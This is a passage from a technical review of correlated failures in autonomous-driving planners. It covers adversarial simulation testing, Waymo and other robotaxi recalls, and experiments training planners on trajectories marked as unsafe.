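In *AdvDiffuser*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of generating hostile traffic, including a version of AdvSim. They prepared each attack using one planner and then tried it on others. One planner followed rules, and the rest were neural networks adapted from traffic simulators. When the attacks had been prepared on a different planner, the rule-based planner crashed in 10–16% of scenes and the neural ones in 15–33%.

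Xie and colleagues conclude that the rule-based planner was the most resistant. But they give no collision rates for the neural planners in ordinary traffic, so the neural planners may have driven worse to begin with. The rule-based planner crashed in 8.5% of scenes even when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. AdvSim raised this to 18.5% when it targeted the rule-based planner directly, and to about 16% when it targeted a neural planner instead. Scenes made for a neural planner therefore caused about three quarters as many extra collisions as scenes made for the rule-based planner, although the two designs are very different. That share is much larger than in the original AdvSim experiment, so how well such scenes transfer evidently depends heavily on the planners and the setup.

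Xie and colleagues found that attacks tended to work best when the model controlling the hostile traffic resembled the planner under attack. They attribute this to the attacker's better predictions of what that planner would do, which suggests that networks of similar design drive alike. The finding doesn't show whether they would also make the same mistake around a stationary obstacle such as a sofa, where the hazard doesn't depend on predicting the car's behaviour.

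Other results suggest that planners can fail differently even after training on the same recordings. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner both learned from nuPlan, but in the tests by Canevaro and colleagues they did badly in different cities:

| Planner | Sindelfingen | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 12 | 62 |
| Diffusion Planner | 49 | 27 |

If the planners had the same weaknesses, we would expect both to do worse in the same city. PLUTO's hand-written rules may explain some of the difference. Filos and colleagues found that even copies of one network can disagree in unfamiliar scenes.

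### Scenes that nobody could survive

Two planners may crash in the same scene without sharing a weakness, for example if a lorry swerves into their lane too suddenly to avoid. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to separate such crashes from avoidable ones. Their system, CARS, trains a hostile vehicle to cause collisions in simulation. After each collision, they replay the hostile vehicle's movements and replace the planner with a careful reference driver, which follows the car's original path and brakes according to a model from a United Nations regulation. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original collision to the planner.

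CARS trained its hostile vehicle against one planner, and 88.7% of that planner's collisions were attributable in this sense. Without any retraining of the hostile vehicle, the share was 87.8% for a close variant of that planner and 86.0% for CTG, which has a different design.

These percentages are the share of each planner's collisions that were attributable, so they don't measure how often each planner crashed or whether the planners failed in the same scenes. The hostile vehicle also reacts to each planner as it drives, so the planners did not face identical scenes. Still, the same attacker caused crashes with different planners, and a driver who braked in time could have avoided most of those crashes. The three planners could have quite different weaknesses that the same attacker can exploit.

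The measure is more useful as a check on other experiments. Xiao and colleagues applied it to Strive, one of the attack methods that Xie and colleagues used, and found that only 7.3% of its collisions were attributable to the planner. If two planners both crash in a scene where the collision isn't attributable to the planner, that is poor evidence of a shared weakness. AdvSim and Challenger check that the recorded driver's trajectory stays safe, but this is a weaker standard, because even a careful driver may not have time to react and find that trajectory.

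The reference driver can brake but not steer, so a crash that a driver could have avoided by swerving may count as unavoidable. This probably explains part of the drop to 57.5% at roundabouts. The main result also depends on the model of careful driving. It changes from 88.7% to 79.7% with one alternative model and to 97.1% with another. All three models would have avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases, and at least one would have avoided it in all but 2.2%.

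Canevaro and colleagues show one extremely crowded scene in which all five of their planners failed. A human driver had managed the scene, since the researchers had discarded any in which the recorded driver collided, left the road or made too little progress. But the pedestrians had adjusted their movements to that driver, and in the simulation they did not adjust to the planner. A single illustrated scene also can't show how often all five planners failed together.

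### What a direct test would measure

Planners can fail in the same scenes because they share training data or a design, because the scenes are difficult, or because the benchmark has a quirk. For example, Hallgarten and colleagues found simulation faults in some nuPlan scenes. Any planner could fail in those scenes, but the faults would not cause shared failures on a real street.

Waymo's difficulty model is the best evidence here that some scenes are harder than others for more than one planner. The model learned from other planners' failures, but it also predicted where Bronstein and colleagues' planners would crash more often. Its score can be treated as a rough estimate of q(x) for Waymo's planners. But because all of these planners came from Waymo and may have learned from similar logs, a high score could mean either that a scene is hard for any planner or that Waymo's data covers it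 badly.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train two planner designs on recordings from each of two fleets, run all four planners on the same scenes in closed loop, and record which scenes each one fails. Suppose there are 10,000 scenes and each planner fails in 100 of them. If the failures were independent, any two planners would share one on average. If planners of different designs share 40 failures when trained on the same data and only 15 when trained on different data, the extra 25 would suggest an effect of the data. The other 14 above chance would still need an explanation, such as difficult scenes or gaps common to both fleets' recordings.

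Measuring how much of the overlap in failures is luck would require several training runs of each planner. A reference driver could identify crashes that nobody could avoid, and a second simulator could expose faults in the first. These checks would not show whether the overlap comes from a lack of failure cases in the training data, since both fleets' recordings would lack them. To test that, researchers would have to add negative examples to some planners' training data while keeping the dangerous scenes with safe answers the same for all.

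None of the driving studies above made this comparison, but existing benchmark runs could supply part of it. In Canevaro and colleagues' tests in new cities, PDM-Closed and CaRL each caused a collision in about 127 of the 1,182 scenarios. If their collisions were independent, they would share about 14 of these scenarios, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 127. A list of the scenarios in which each planner caused a collision would show how many they share, without any new training.

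## Repeated failures in robotaxi fleets

Hundreds of cars in a robotaxi fleet can make the same mistake because they drive with the same software. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup was facing one way and moving another. Identical planners are the extreme case of the shared-failure formula, since nearly all copies will fail in a scene where one fails.

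Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. A robotaxi recall usually means that the company reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, and installs new software. The counts and causes in the report come from the company.

The table lists five later recalls. Details of the first three come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Details of the two November recalls come from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

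| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | New software by 29 June 2026 |
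| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | At least 1 collision | New software by 6 November 2026 |

In each of the first three filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. The vehicle counts therefore measure how many cars shared the defect, though far fewer of them failed.

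Press reports give different figures for the November count. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but the June filing has the same number, so the report probably reused it. Rivers's figure of 4,488 is more plausible because it includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, and the fleet had been growing all year.

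### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that these features caused no problems around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

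The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A car stopped for a school bus could now wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). That month, Waymo's engineers traced the cause while looking into why its cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

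This mistake came from combining new predictions with an old priority, and a simple shortage of examples doesn't explain it well. Earlier versions of the software did not make it, so the cars, like Bloomfield and colleagues' retrained network, got worse at something they had been able to do. More recordings of school buses might have helped Waymo catch the mistake in testing.

### After the school-bus fix

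The Austin school district counted 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and schools in Atlanta counted six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The district told Waymo that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended", as Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

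Five of the Austin violations happened in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News's *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The cars in the November cases may still have been waiting for the update, but the car in the December case must already have had it.

In mid-December, the district brought buses and stop-arm equipment to a parking lot for half a day so that Waymo could record them. By mid-January the district had reported at least four more violations, according to *Austin's school-bus incidents have become a test of autonomous learning claims*, a Developments Today summary of a Wired article. It is unclear whether the cars on the road in January had software that used the new recordings, so the violations do not establish that the extra data failed to help. The recordings showed buses and their signals but no failures, so they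 were more likely to improve recognition than to teach a planner what to avoid.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update was an adequate remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, somewhat fewer than the recall did, perhaps because Waymo had retired some cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny based on the regulator's document.

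Without the total and the dates, "a majority" could mean that the fix worked fairly well or hardly at all. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete. Suppose 40% of the incidents happened in those two months and 60% afterwards. If the count runs until the query opened, the later period is nearly a year long, and the monthly rate fell by about three quarters. If the count ends on 20 January 2026, when Waymo's answers to NHTSA were due, the two periods are about equally long, and the rate rose by half. School holidays and changes in the fleet would alter both figures.

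Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem may have become much rarer, although a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone reporting it. The later incidents may also have a different cause from the one Waymo described in the recall. Its November update included other changes to how cars behave around school buses, which suggests that the engineers knew of more than one problem. Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it linked to the cause described in the recall, which makes it hard to reconcile with the count of violations.

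### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and again in the autumn after a software fix. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo then restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

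These 13 events fell on three of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. If each had been equally likely on any of those days, we would expect them to fall on about 11 different days. This isn't a proper statistical test, because Waymo chose which events to describe and restricted freeway driving for part of the period. But the clustering is what we would expect from a common-mode failure, for example when a road crew closes a lane and several cars with the same weakness reach it on the same day.

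Waymo did not report how many of its cars handled the same closures correctly. If only seven cars reached the cones on 18 May and all seven drove through, failure was nearly certain in that situation. If 300 cars reached the cones and seven drove through, failure depended on small differences, such as a lorry blocking the view, and would be much less correlated between cars, even with identical software.

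The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that three cars entered a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

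California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its autonomous cars from state freeways. The ban became public six days later. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in all five areas that had it (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). To return to California's freeways, the company must show that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

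Waymo says that in the autumn problem, cars entered closed lanes and kept driving in them in unusual circumstances. The June update may not have covered these circumstances, or it may have had less effect than Waymo expected. The changes Waymo made for construction zones in April and June did not stop cars from entering them.

### Floodwater and hidden police officers

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, which is reasonable because they all share the same software.

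Detection worked at least partly here. Similarly, in Cercola and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo-1.5 detected obstacles but still planned to drive into them. The planner may not have been at fault in the robotaxi case, however, because perception may have given only a vague estimate of the water's depth, or a written rule may have allowed slow driving through water.

Waymo's first response was to keep cars away from roads and weather where flooding was likely. This protects passengers immediately, but it doesn't make the planner better at handling floods, and it gives the fleet fewer chances to record floods.

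The hand-signal recall came after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember the last instruction and wait. The software may have failed to retain the instruction, or it may have treated the officer's disappearance as a signal to go, and these faults would need different fixes.

### When too many cars ask for help

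On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind.

Each request may have been sensible by itself, but requests can arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. The same software would cause no trouble on an ordinary day with two or three broken traffic lights, so a test of one car at one junction with its lights out could not reveal the problem.

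This is a common-mode failure, but the planners did not all choose dangerous trajectories. More training examples of dark junctions might make the planner ask for help less often, but examples of crashes would not address the shortage of staff.

### Moving on after a collision

In the essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Aleksandar Bauranov argues that different companies' robotaxis have repeated the same mistake after collisions. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

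Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and, like the Cruise car, tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Bauranov concludes from NHTSA's incident database that, in the two years since the Cruise crash, robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

The essay supports the claim that the behaviour recurs. But it doesn't give the number of these cases, or the number in which a robotaxi stayed still after contact, so we can't tell how common the behaviour is or whether it has become rarer. The database also omits near misses. Tesla redacts its descriptions of what happened, and Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, so the data allows little comparison between companies.

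Recalls at two other companies strengthen the case. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed put. In May 2025, an electric scooter hit a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and the rider fell beside the car. The car began to move again but did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox then recalled 270 vehicles.

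Moving out of traffic is good advice after a minor crash, so separate teams could all have designed it into their cars without planning enough for a person under or beside the vehicle. Knight and Leveson's students similarly made some of the same mistakes even though they worked independently. The companies may also all lack recordings of what happens just after a collision. Gerstenecker and colleagues lacked such recordings when their planner kept accelerating. This is one of the few situations where recordings of failures, labeled with the right response, would provide information that recordings of careful driving can't.

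Bauranov wants NHTSA to be able to make every operator test for a dangerous behaviour once one company's cars have shown it. The regulator would define what the vehicle must not do and leave the software to the company. This approach would help even when two companies' cars fail for different reasons.

### Red lights at one Maryland junction

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies more heavily on learning, and Tesla describes recent versions as end-to-end neural networks. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. Several of the reported violations happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told the regulator that it had dealt with the problem there.

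Several cars failing at one junction is good evidence that the shared software could not handle something about that junction. The cameras may have missed an oddly placed traffic light, or the planner may have learned to drive through junctions with that layout. The system also requires a human driver to watch the road, so in each case a person did not intervene in time. Tesla did not say in its statement whether it retrained the network or corrected something specific to that junction.

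### Crashes per mile

A fleet can have weaknesses like these and still crash less often than human drivers. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human driving. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

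Waymo made these comparisons itself. Its employees also wrote a peer-reviewed version covering 56.7 million miles. Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead of police records and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The insurance data is a useful check because drivers don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo still took part in the analysis.

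The effect is probably too large for errors in the human benchmark to explain all of it. However, the comparisons measure the whole service, including remote assistance and the choice of roads and weather, so keeping cars away from floods, for example, lowers the crash rate without improving the planner.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Bauranov writes that Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two fatalities. That is 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 for all American driving in 2025. With only two deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a ninth of the national rate to three times it. The count also doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were at fault, and the national figure includes rural roads where Waymo does not operate.

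Crash rates also miss many of the shared weaknesses described above. None of the events behind the school-bus recall or the two freeway recalls led to a collision, so Waymo's crash rate doesn't count them. It does count the January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica school. NHTSA (2026) is investigating that case separately, but one collision isn't enough to tell whether other cars would have done the same.

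An average from calm years can also leave out rare events that affect many cars at once. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes a year on a fleet's routes, and the fleet causes 18, matching Waymo's 82% reduction. Once every ten years, a faulty update or a freak storm causes another 100 in a single day. Over ten years the fleet has 280 crashes and human drivers have 1,000, so the true reduction is 72%. Measurements from any other year would still show 82%. The fleet is much safer than human drivers on either figure, but over a third of its crashes happen on one day, when hospitals and remote staff are least able to cope.

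### What the recall reports leave open

Waymo left the field for the defect's cause empty in its school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings with NHTSA. Its description of each defect gives some explanation, but not enough to tell whether perception, a written rule or a learned planner caused the failures.

Waymo wrote that its cars drove into construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. If they failed to recognise it, even a perfect planner could have driven in, because it would have had wrong information about the road. If they recognised it but gave it too little priority, the cause could be a hand-set weight or something the planner had learned. Waymo's explanation of the school-bus failures involves both a prediction and a priority, and Waymo does not say how much of either came from training.

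Engineers could narrow down the cause by replaying a recorded failure in simulation. They could first correct the perception output, by marking the closed lane or the stop arm, and see whether the car still drove on. If it did, they could change the rules and the learned planner one at a time. To find out whether the planner failed because its training data lacked such cases, they would also have to retrain it with and without them and test both versions on new lane closures and stopped school buses. Waymo's filings report no such comparison. Even if the June software update worked, that would not identify the cause, because the update changed recognition, priorities and speed together.

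## Training on trajectories marked as wrong

Waymo's filings don't show whether training on examples of the failures would have changed how its cars drive. Researchers have tested this more directly on benchmarks by training the same planner with and without negative examples. They don't need real crashes to produce these examples, because a program can try a different trajectory in a recorded scene and check whether the car would hit something or leave the road.

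### Artificial collisions in 2018

ChauffeurNet, the Waymo planner of Bansal and colleagues, was an early attempt. The team removed long stops and motorway driving from the recordings, which left about 26 million examples (the paper's abstract gives 30 million), none with a real collision. To penalise collisions anyway, they had the network estimate how likely the car was to cover each 20-centimetre square of a map at each future moment:

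collision loss = average over all squares of (chance that the car covers the square) × (1 if another road user covers it, otherwise 0)

A second loss does the same for squares that are off the road.

These losses have little effect if the planner trains only on good driving. Once it copies the expert closely, its plans no longer overlap with anything, and the collision loss is close to zero. The shifted trajectories that the team made to simulate recoveries keep the losses above zero, because some of them hit another car or leave the road.

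However, when a shifted trajectory hits a parked car, the imitation loss still trains the network to copy it, while the collision loss penalises it. Bansal and colleagues therefore switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, leaving only the other losses.

They tested five versions in simulation. The first used plain cloning, the second added the shifted trajectories, and the third also added the extra losses. The last two kept both additions and weakened the imitation loss, each in a different way. In one test, the car had to pass a parked vehicle, at four locations and five starting speeds. In another, it approached a bend off-centre and pointing the wrong way, with 20 combinations of position and speed.

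| Version | Hit the parked vehicle | Recovered before the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | about half the time | never |
| With shifted trajectories | about half | at least half the time |
| With collision, off-road and other extra losses | about half | at least half |
| With the imitation loss at half strength | about half | always |
| With the imitation loss switched off at random instead | 10% | always |

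Shifted trajectories clearly helped the car recover. Adding the penalties made no obvious difference in either test until the team also weakened the imitation loss. Only the last version usually got past the parked vehicle, crashing in two of 20 attempts (10%). Bansal and colleagues warn against treating this rate as a measure of absolute performance, because at the highest starting speeds the car may not have had enough time to steer around the vehicle.

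The last version sometimes grazed the left edge of the road when it tried to pass a much slower car, and the version with a half-strength imitation loss did better in that situation. In an open-loop test, the last version also matched recorded human driving less closely than plain cloning did, although it drove far better.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of negative examples. A shifted trajectory can be a recovery, a failure or both, and the extra losses also trained the network to follow the shape of the expert's path and predict how other road users would move.

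### Choosing the wrong trajectory

Shang and colleagues wanted their planner, DriveDPO, to tell apart safe and unsafe trajectories that both look human, which a symmetric imitation loss can't do. It chooses among 8,192 candidate trajectories, and it learns in two stages. In the first, training moves the planner's probability for each candidate towards a target proportional to

PDMS × similarity^0.1

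Here similarity measures how close the candidate is to the human's trajectory. Similarity has little effect because its exponent is small. A candidate with the same PDMS as another but a thousandth of its similarity still gets half its probability. A candidate that hits another road user has a PDMS of 0 and gets almost no probability. The planner therefore learns from many bad trajectories in every scene before the second stage begins.

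The second stage uses pairs of candidates, one preferred and one rejected. Shang and colleagues draw 1,024 candidates according to the planner's own probabilities and prefer the one with the highest first-stage target. They reject the candidate closest to the human's trajectory among those with a PDMS below 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because a planner that copies humans could easily choose it. At the red light, this might be a plan that brakes slightly late and stops one metre into the car ahead. Rejecting the candidate with the lowest target, which might accelerate into that car, would be less useful because the planner would rarely choose it anyway.

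The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ( 0.1 × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where w is the preferred trajectory, l is the rejected one, π is the planner's current probability for a trajectory, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy of the planner. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the planner makes the preferred trajectory more likely, compared with the copy, or the rejected one less likely. At first the planner and the copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the preferred trajectory's probability and halves the rejected one's, the bracket is 1.39 and the loss is 0.626.

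Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also fall when both trajectories become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Shang and colleagues keep the first-stage loss active during the second stage, which should limit this effect.

The full method scored a PDMS of 90.0 on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the road | PDMS |
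|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, similarity to the human only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| First stage, PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 87.2 |
| First stage, both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Second stage, rejecting the lowest target | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| Second stage, rejecting the unsafe candidate nearest the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 89.7 |
| Second stage, rejecting the unsafe candidate nearest the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |

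Most of the improvement came from adding safety scores in the first stage, which raised the PDMS by 6.3 points. The preference stage added another 1.2 points. Some of that smaller gain may come from longer training, because the preference stage added ten passes through the data to the original thirty, and the ablation doesn't include a planner given ten more passes of first-stage training instead.

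The choice of rejected trajectory is a fairer comparison, since all three versions went through both stages. Rejecting the unsafe candidate nearest the human's was worth 0.7 points over rejecting the lowest target. (In their text, Shang and colleagues put this gain at 1.2 points, but their table shows that 1.2 is the gain over having no second stage.)

In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO successfully completed 30.6% of the 220 routes, compared with 30.0% for TCP, an older planner, a difference of about one route. Shang and colleagues did not test a version without the preference stage on Bench2Drive, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of negative examples.

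### Small violations and near misses

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, compared well-chosen extra trajectories with an equal number of random ones. They left two existing planners unchanged and trained a separate scorer network to choose among each planner's 20 or 8 proposals.

They made the extra trajectories by shifting the human's path towards danger in small steps. If the human stayed two metres inside the edge of the road, one shifted trajectory stays 0.6 metres inside it, and three others cross it by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres. A similar set moves the car forwards, so that one trajectory stops half a metre behind the vehicle ahead and three others overlap it by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres. The scorer therefore trains on examples from both sides of the boundary.

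| Scorer's training data | EPDMS with DiffusionDrive | EPDMS with MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| The same, plus random trajectories | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| The same, plus trajectories near the boundary | 90.05 | 90.41 |

The gains are small, but larger than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of at most 0.06 over three runs). Random trajectories barely helped, which agrees with the DriveDPO result that wrong trajectories are more useful when they are nearly right.

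The kind of failure also mattered. With DiffusionDrive, sideways shifts alone produced the whole improvement in staying on the road, and forward shifts alone produced nearly all the improvement in avoiding collisions. A scorer trained on many departures from the road therefore won't necessarily get better at avoiding other vehicles. Since a quarter of the planned shifts were near misses that still counted as safe, the gain may not come from the negative examples alone.

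In robotics, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) report a similar idea in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* They trained a simulated robot arm to lift a cube, using 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations by a human operator. They found that they could identify the useful failures by measuring how much the network's attention differed between failures and successes. Their method keeps the failures with the smallest differences, on the theory that these attempts nearly succeeded.

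Much of a failed attempt may be worth copying. *CARF* (2026) divides failed robot demonstrations into segments, then trains the robot to imitate those that made progress and avoid those that caused the failure. A recording of a car crash could similarly contain nine seconds of good driving and one bad decision, so labelling the whole trajectory as wrong would discard useful examples.

### Pushing plans away from nearby failures

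DriveDPO's preference loss needs a planner that assigns a probability to each candidate trajectory. Many newer planners turn random noise into a trajectory, which makes these probabilities harder to obtain. Another option is to penalise a plan for being too close to a known failure. BeyondDrive, published in 2026, does this by generating trajectories with a flow-matching network, selecting the unsafe ones that are close to the expert's, and using a loss that pushes the planner's output away from those unsafe trajectories.

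*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a method called NegWAM, applied to a network that predicts future camera images together with the car's trajectory. The planner's own plans were a poor source of failures because eight plans for the same scene differed by only two centimetres on average, so the researchers searched a fixed list of about 16,000 four-second trajectories instead.

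For each training scene, they kept the trajectories whose average distance from the expert's was less than a metre. They scored these with NAVSIM's program, with the other road users repeating their recorded movements, and stored every trajectory with an EPDMS of zero. After removing those less than 0.3 metres from the expert's, they drew up to 16 at random each time the scene came up in training. About 86% of the training examples had at least one such negative, and the negatives' median distance from the expert's trajectory was 0.8 metres.

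If a is the negative's distance from the expert's trajectory, and d is its distance from the planner's current trajectory, the repulsion loss is

repulsion loss = max(0, 0.9a − d)

Suppose a negative passes 0.8 metres from the expert's path, and the plan is 0.5 metres from the negative. The loss is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and it falls to zero once the plan is at least 0.72 metres from the negative. A plan that matches the expert exactly is 0.8 metres away, so its loss is zero. The loss never penalises perfect imitation, because the margin is always 90% of the expert's distance from the negative. A fixed margin of 0.5 metres would penalise perfect imitation if the negative were 0.3 metres from the expert's path.

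The repulsion loss depends on the plan's distance from the negative, but not on its direction. If the expert drives past a wall, the negative is 0.8 metres closer to the wall, and the plan is 0.3 metres beyond the negative, the loss is 0.42. Moving the plan further into the wall would reduce the loss. The imitation loss, which Zhang and colleagues keep active throughout, has to pull the plan back toward the expert's trajectory.

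The second part of the method trains the same network to rank trajectories. The network receives the current camera image with the expert's trajectory and, separately, with each of the negatives, and gives every trajectory a score s:

ranking loss = −log( e^(s⁺/0.1) / [ e^(s⁺/0.1) + Σ e^(s⁻/0.1) ] )

Here s⁺ is the expert's score, and the sum runs over the negatives' scores s⁻. With one negative, the loss is 0.13 if the expert scores 0.2 higher than the negative and 2.13 if it scores 0.2 lower. Zhang and colleagues remove the scoring part after training, so it affects driving only through what the shared network has learned.

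The paper illustrates the ranking with three trajectories from different cities, each of which scored highest in its own scene. But this could mean only that the network can match a left turn to a junction. It doesn't show that the network can tell a safe left turn from a slightly unsafe one.

### Results on hard scenes

NegWAM's main test used navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, which includes the second stage with synthetic follow-up scenes. All the versions below started from the same trained planner, and those trained further had the same number of extra steps.

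| Training | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 37.7 |
| Further ordinary training | 38.2 |
| With the ranking loss | 38.8 |
| With the repulsion loss | 39.1 |
| With both losses | 40.4 |

This is the best controlled of these tests of negative examples, because the second version accounts for longer training. Adding the negatives raised the score by 2.2 points. BeyondDrive scored 38.8 when Zhang and colleagues added it to the same planner with its original negatives, although its developers might have tuned it better. On ordinary test scenes, NegWAM scored 93.3, compared with 92.2 before further training, so it improved on hard scenes without getting worse at routine driving.

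The 2.2-point gain may be slightly too high. NAVSIM has no separate set of scenes for choosing settings, so the researchers compared settings on navhard itself. The seven combinations they report scored between 39.0 and 40.4, and the main result is the best of them. Even the worst beat further ordinary training by 0.8 points, but they ran the ordinary training only once, so we don't know how much its score varies by chance.

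NegWAM's improvement came mostly from staying on the road:

| Part of the score | Before further training | With NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision, original scenes | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| No at-fault collision, follow-up scenes | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Stayed on the road, original scenes | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| Stayed on the road, follow-up scenes | 75.8 | 78.0 |

The collision scores fell slightly. They also fell on ordinary scenes, from 98.4 to 98.1. This may be because most of the negatives left the road, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many failed in each way. BeyondDrive's negatives raised the collision score in the follow-up scenes to 81.2, so a different choice of negatives might help with collisions.

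Two failures that Zhang and colleagues illustrate are also collisions. In one, the expert overtook a stopped vehicle on the left, but NegWAM drove straight into it. The planner trained without negatives slowed down and stayed behind. In the other, NegWAM turned too close to a vehicle in the lane it was entering. In a more successful example, NegWAM moved away from a parked car as someone opened the door.

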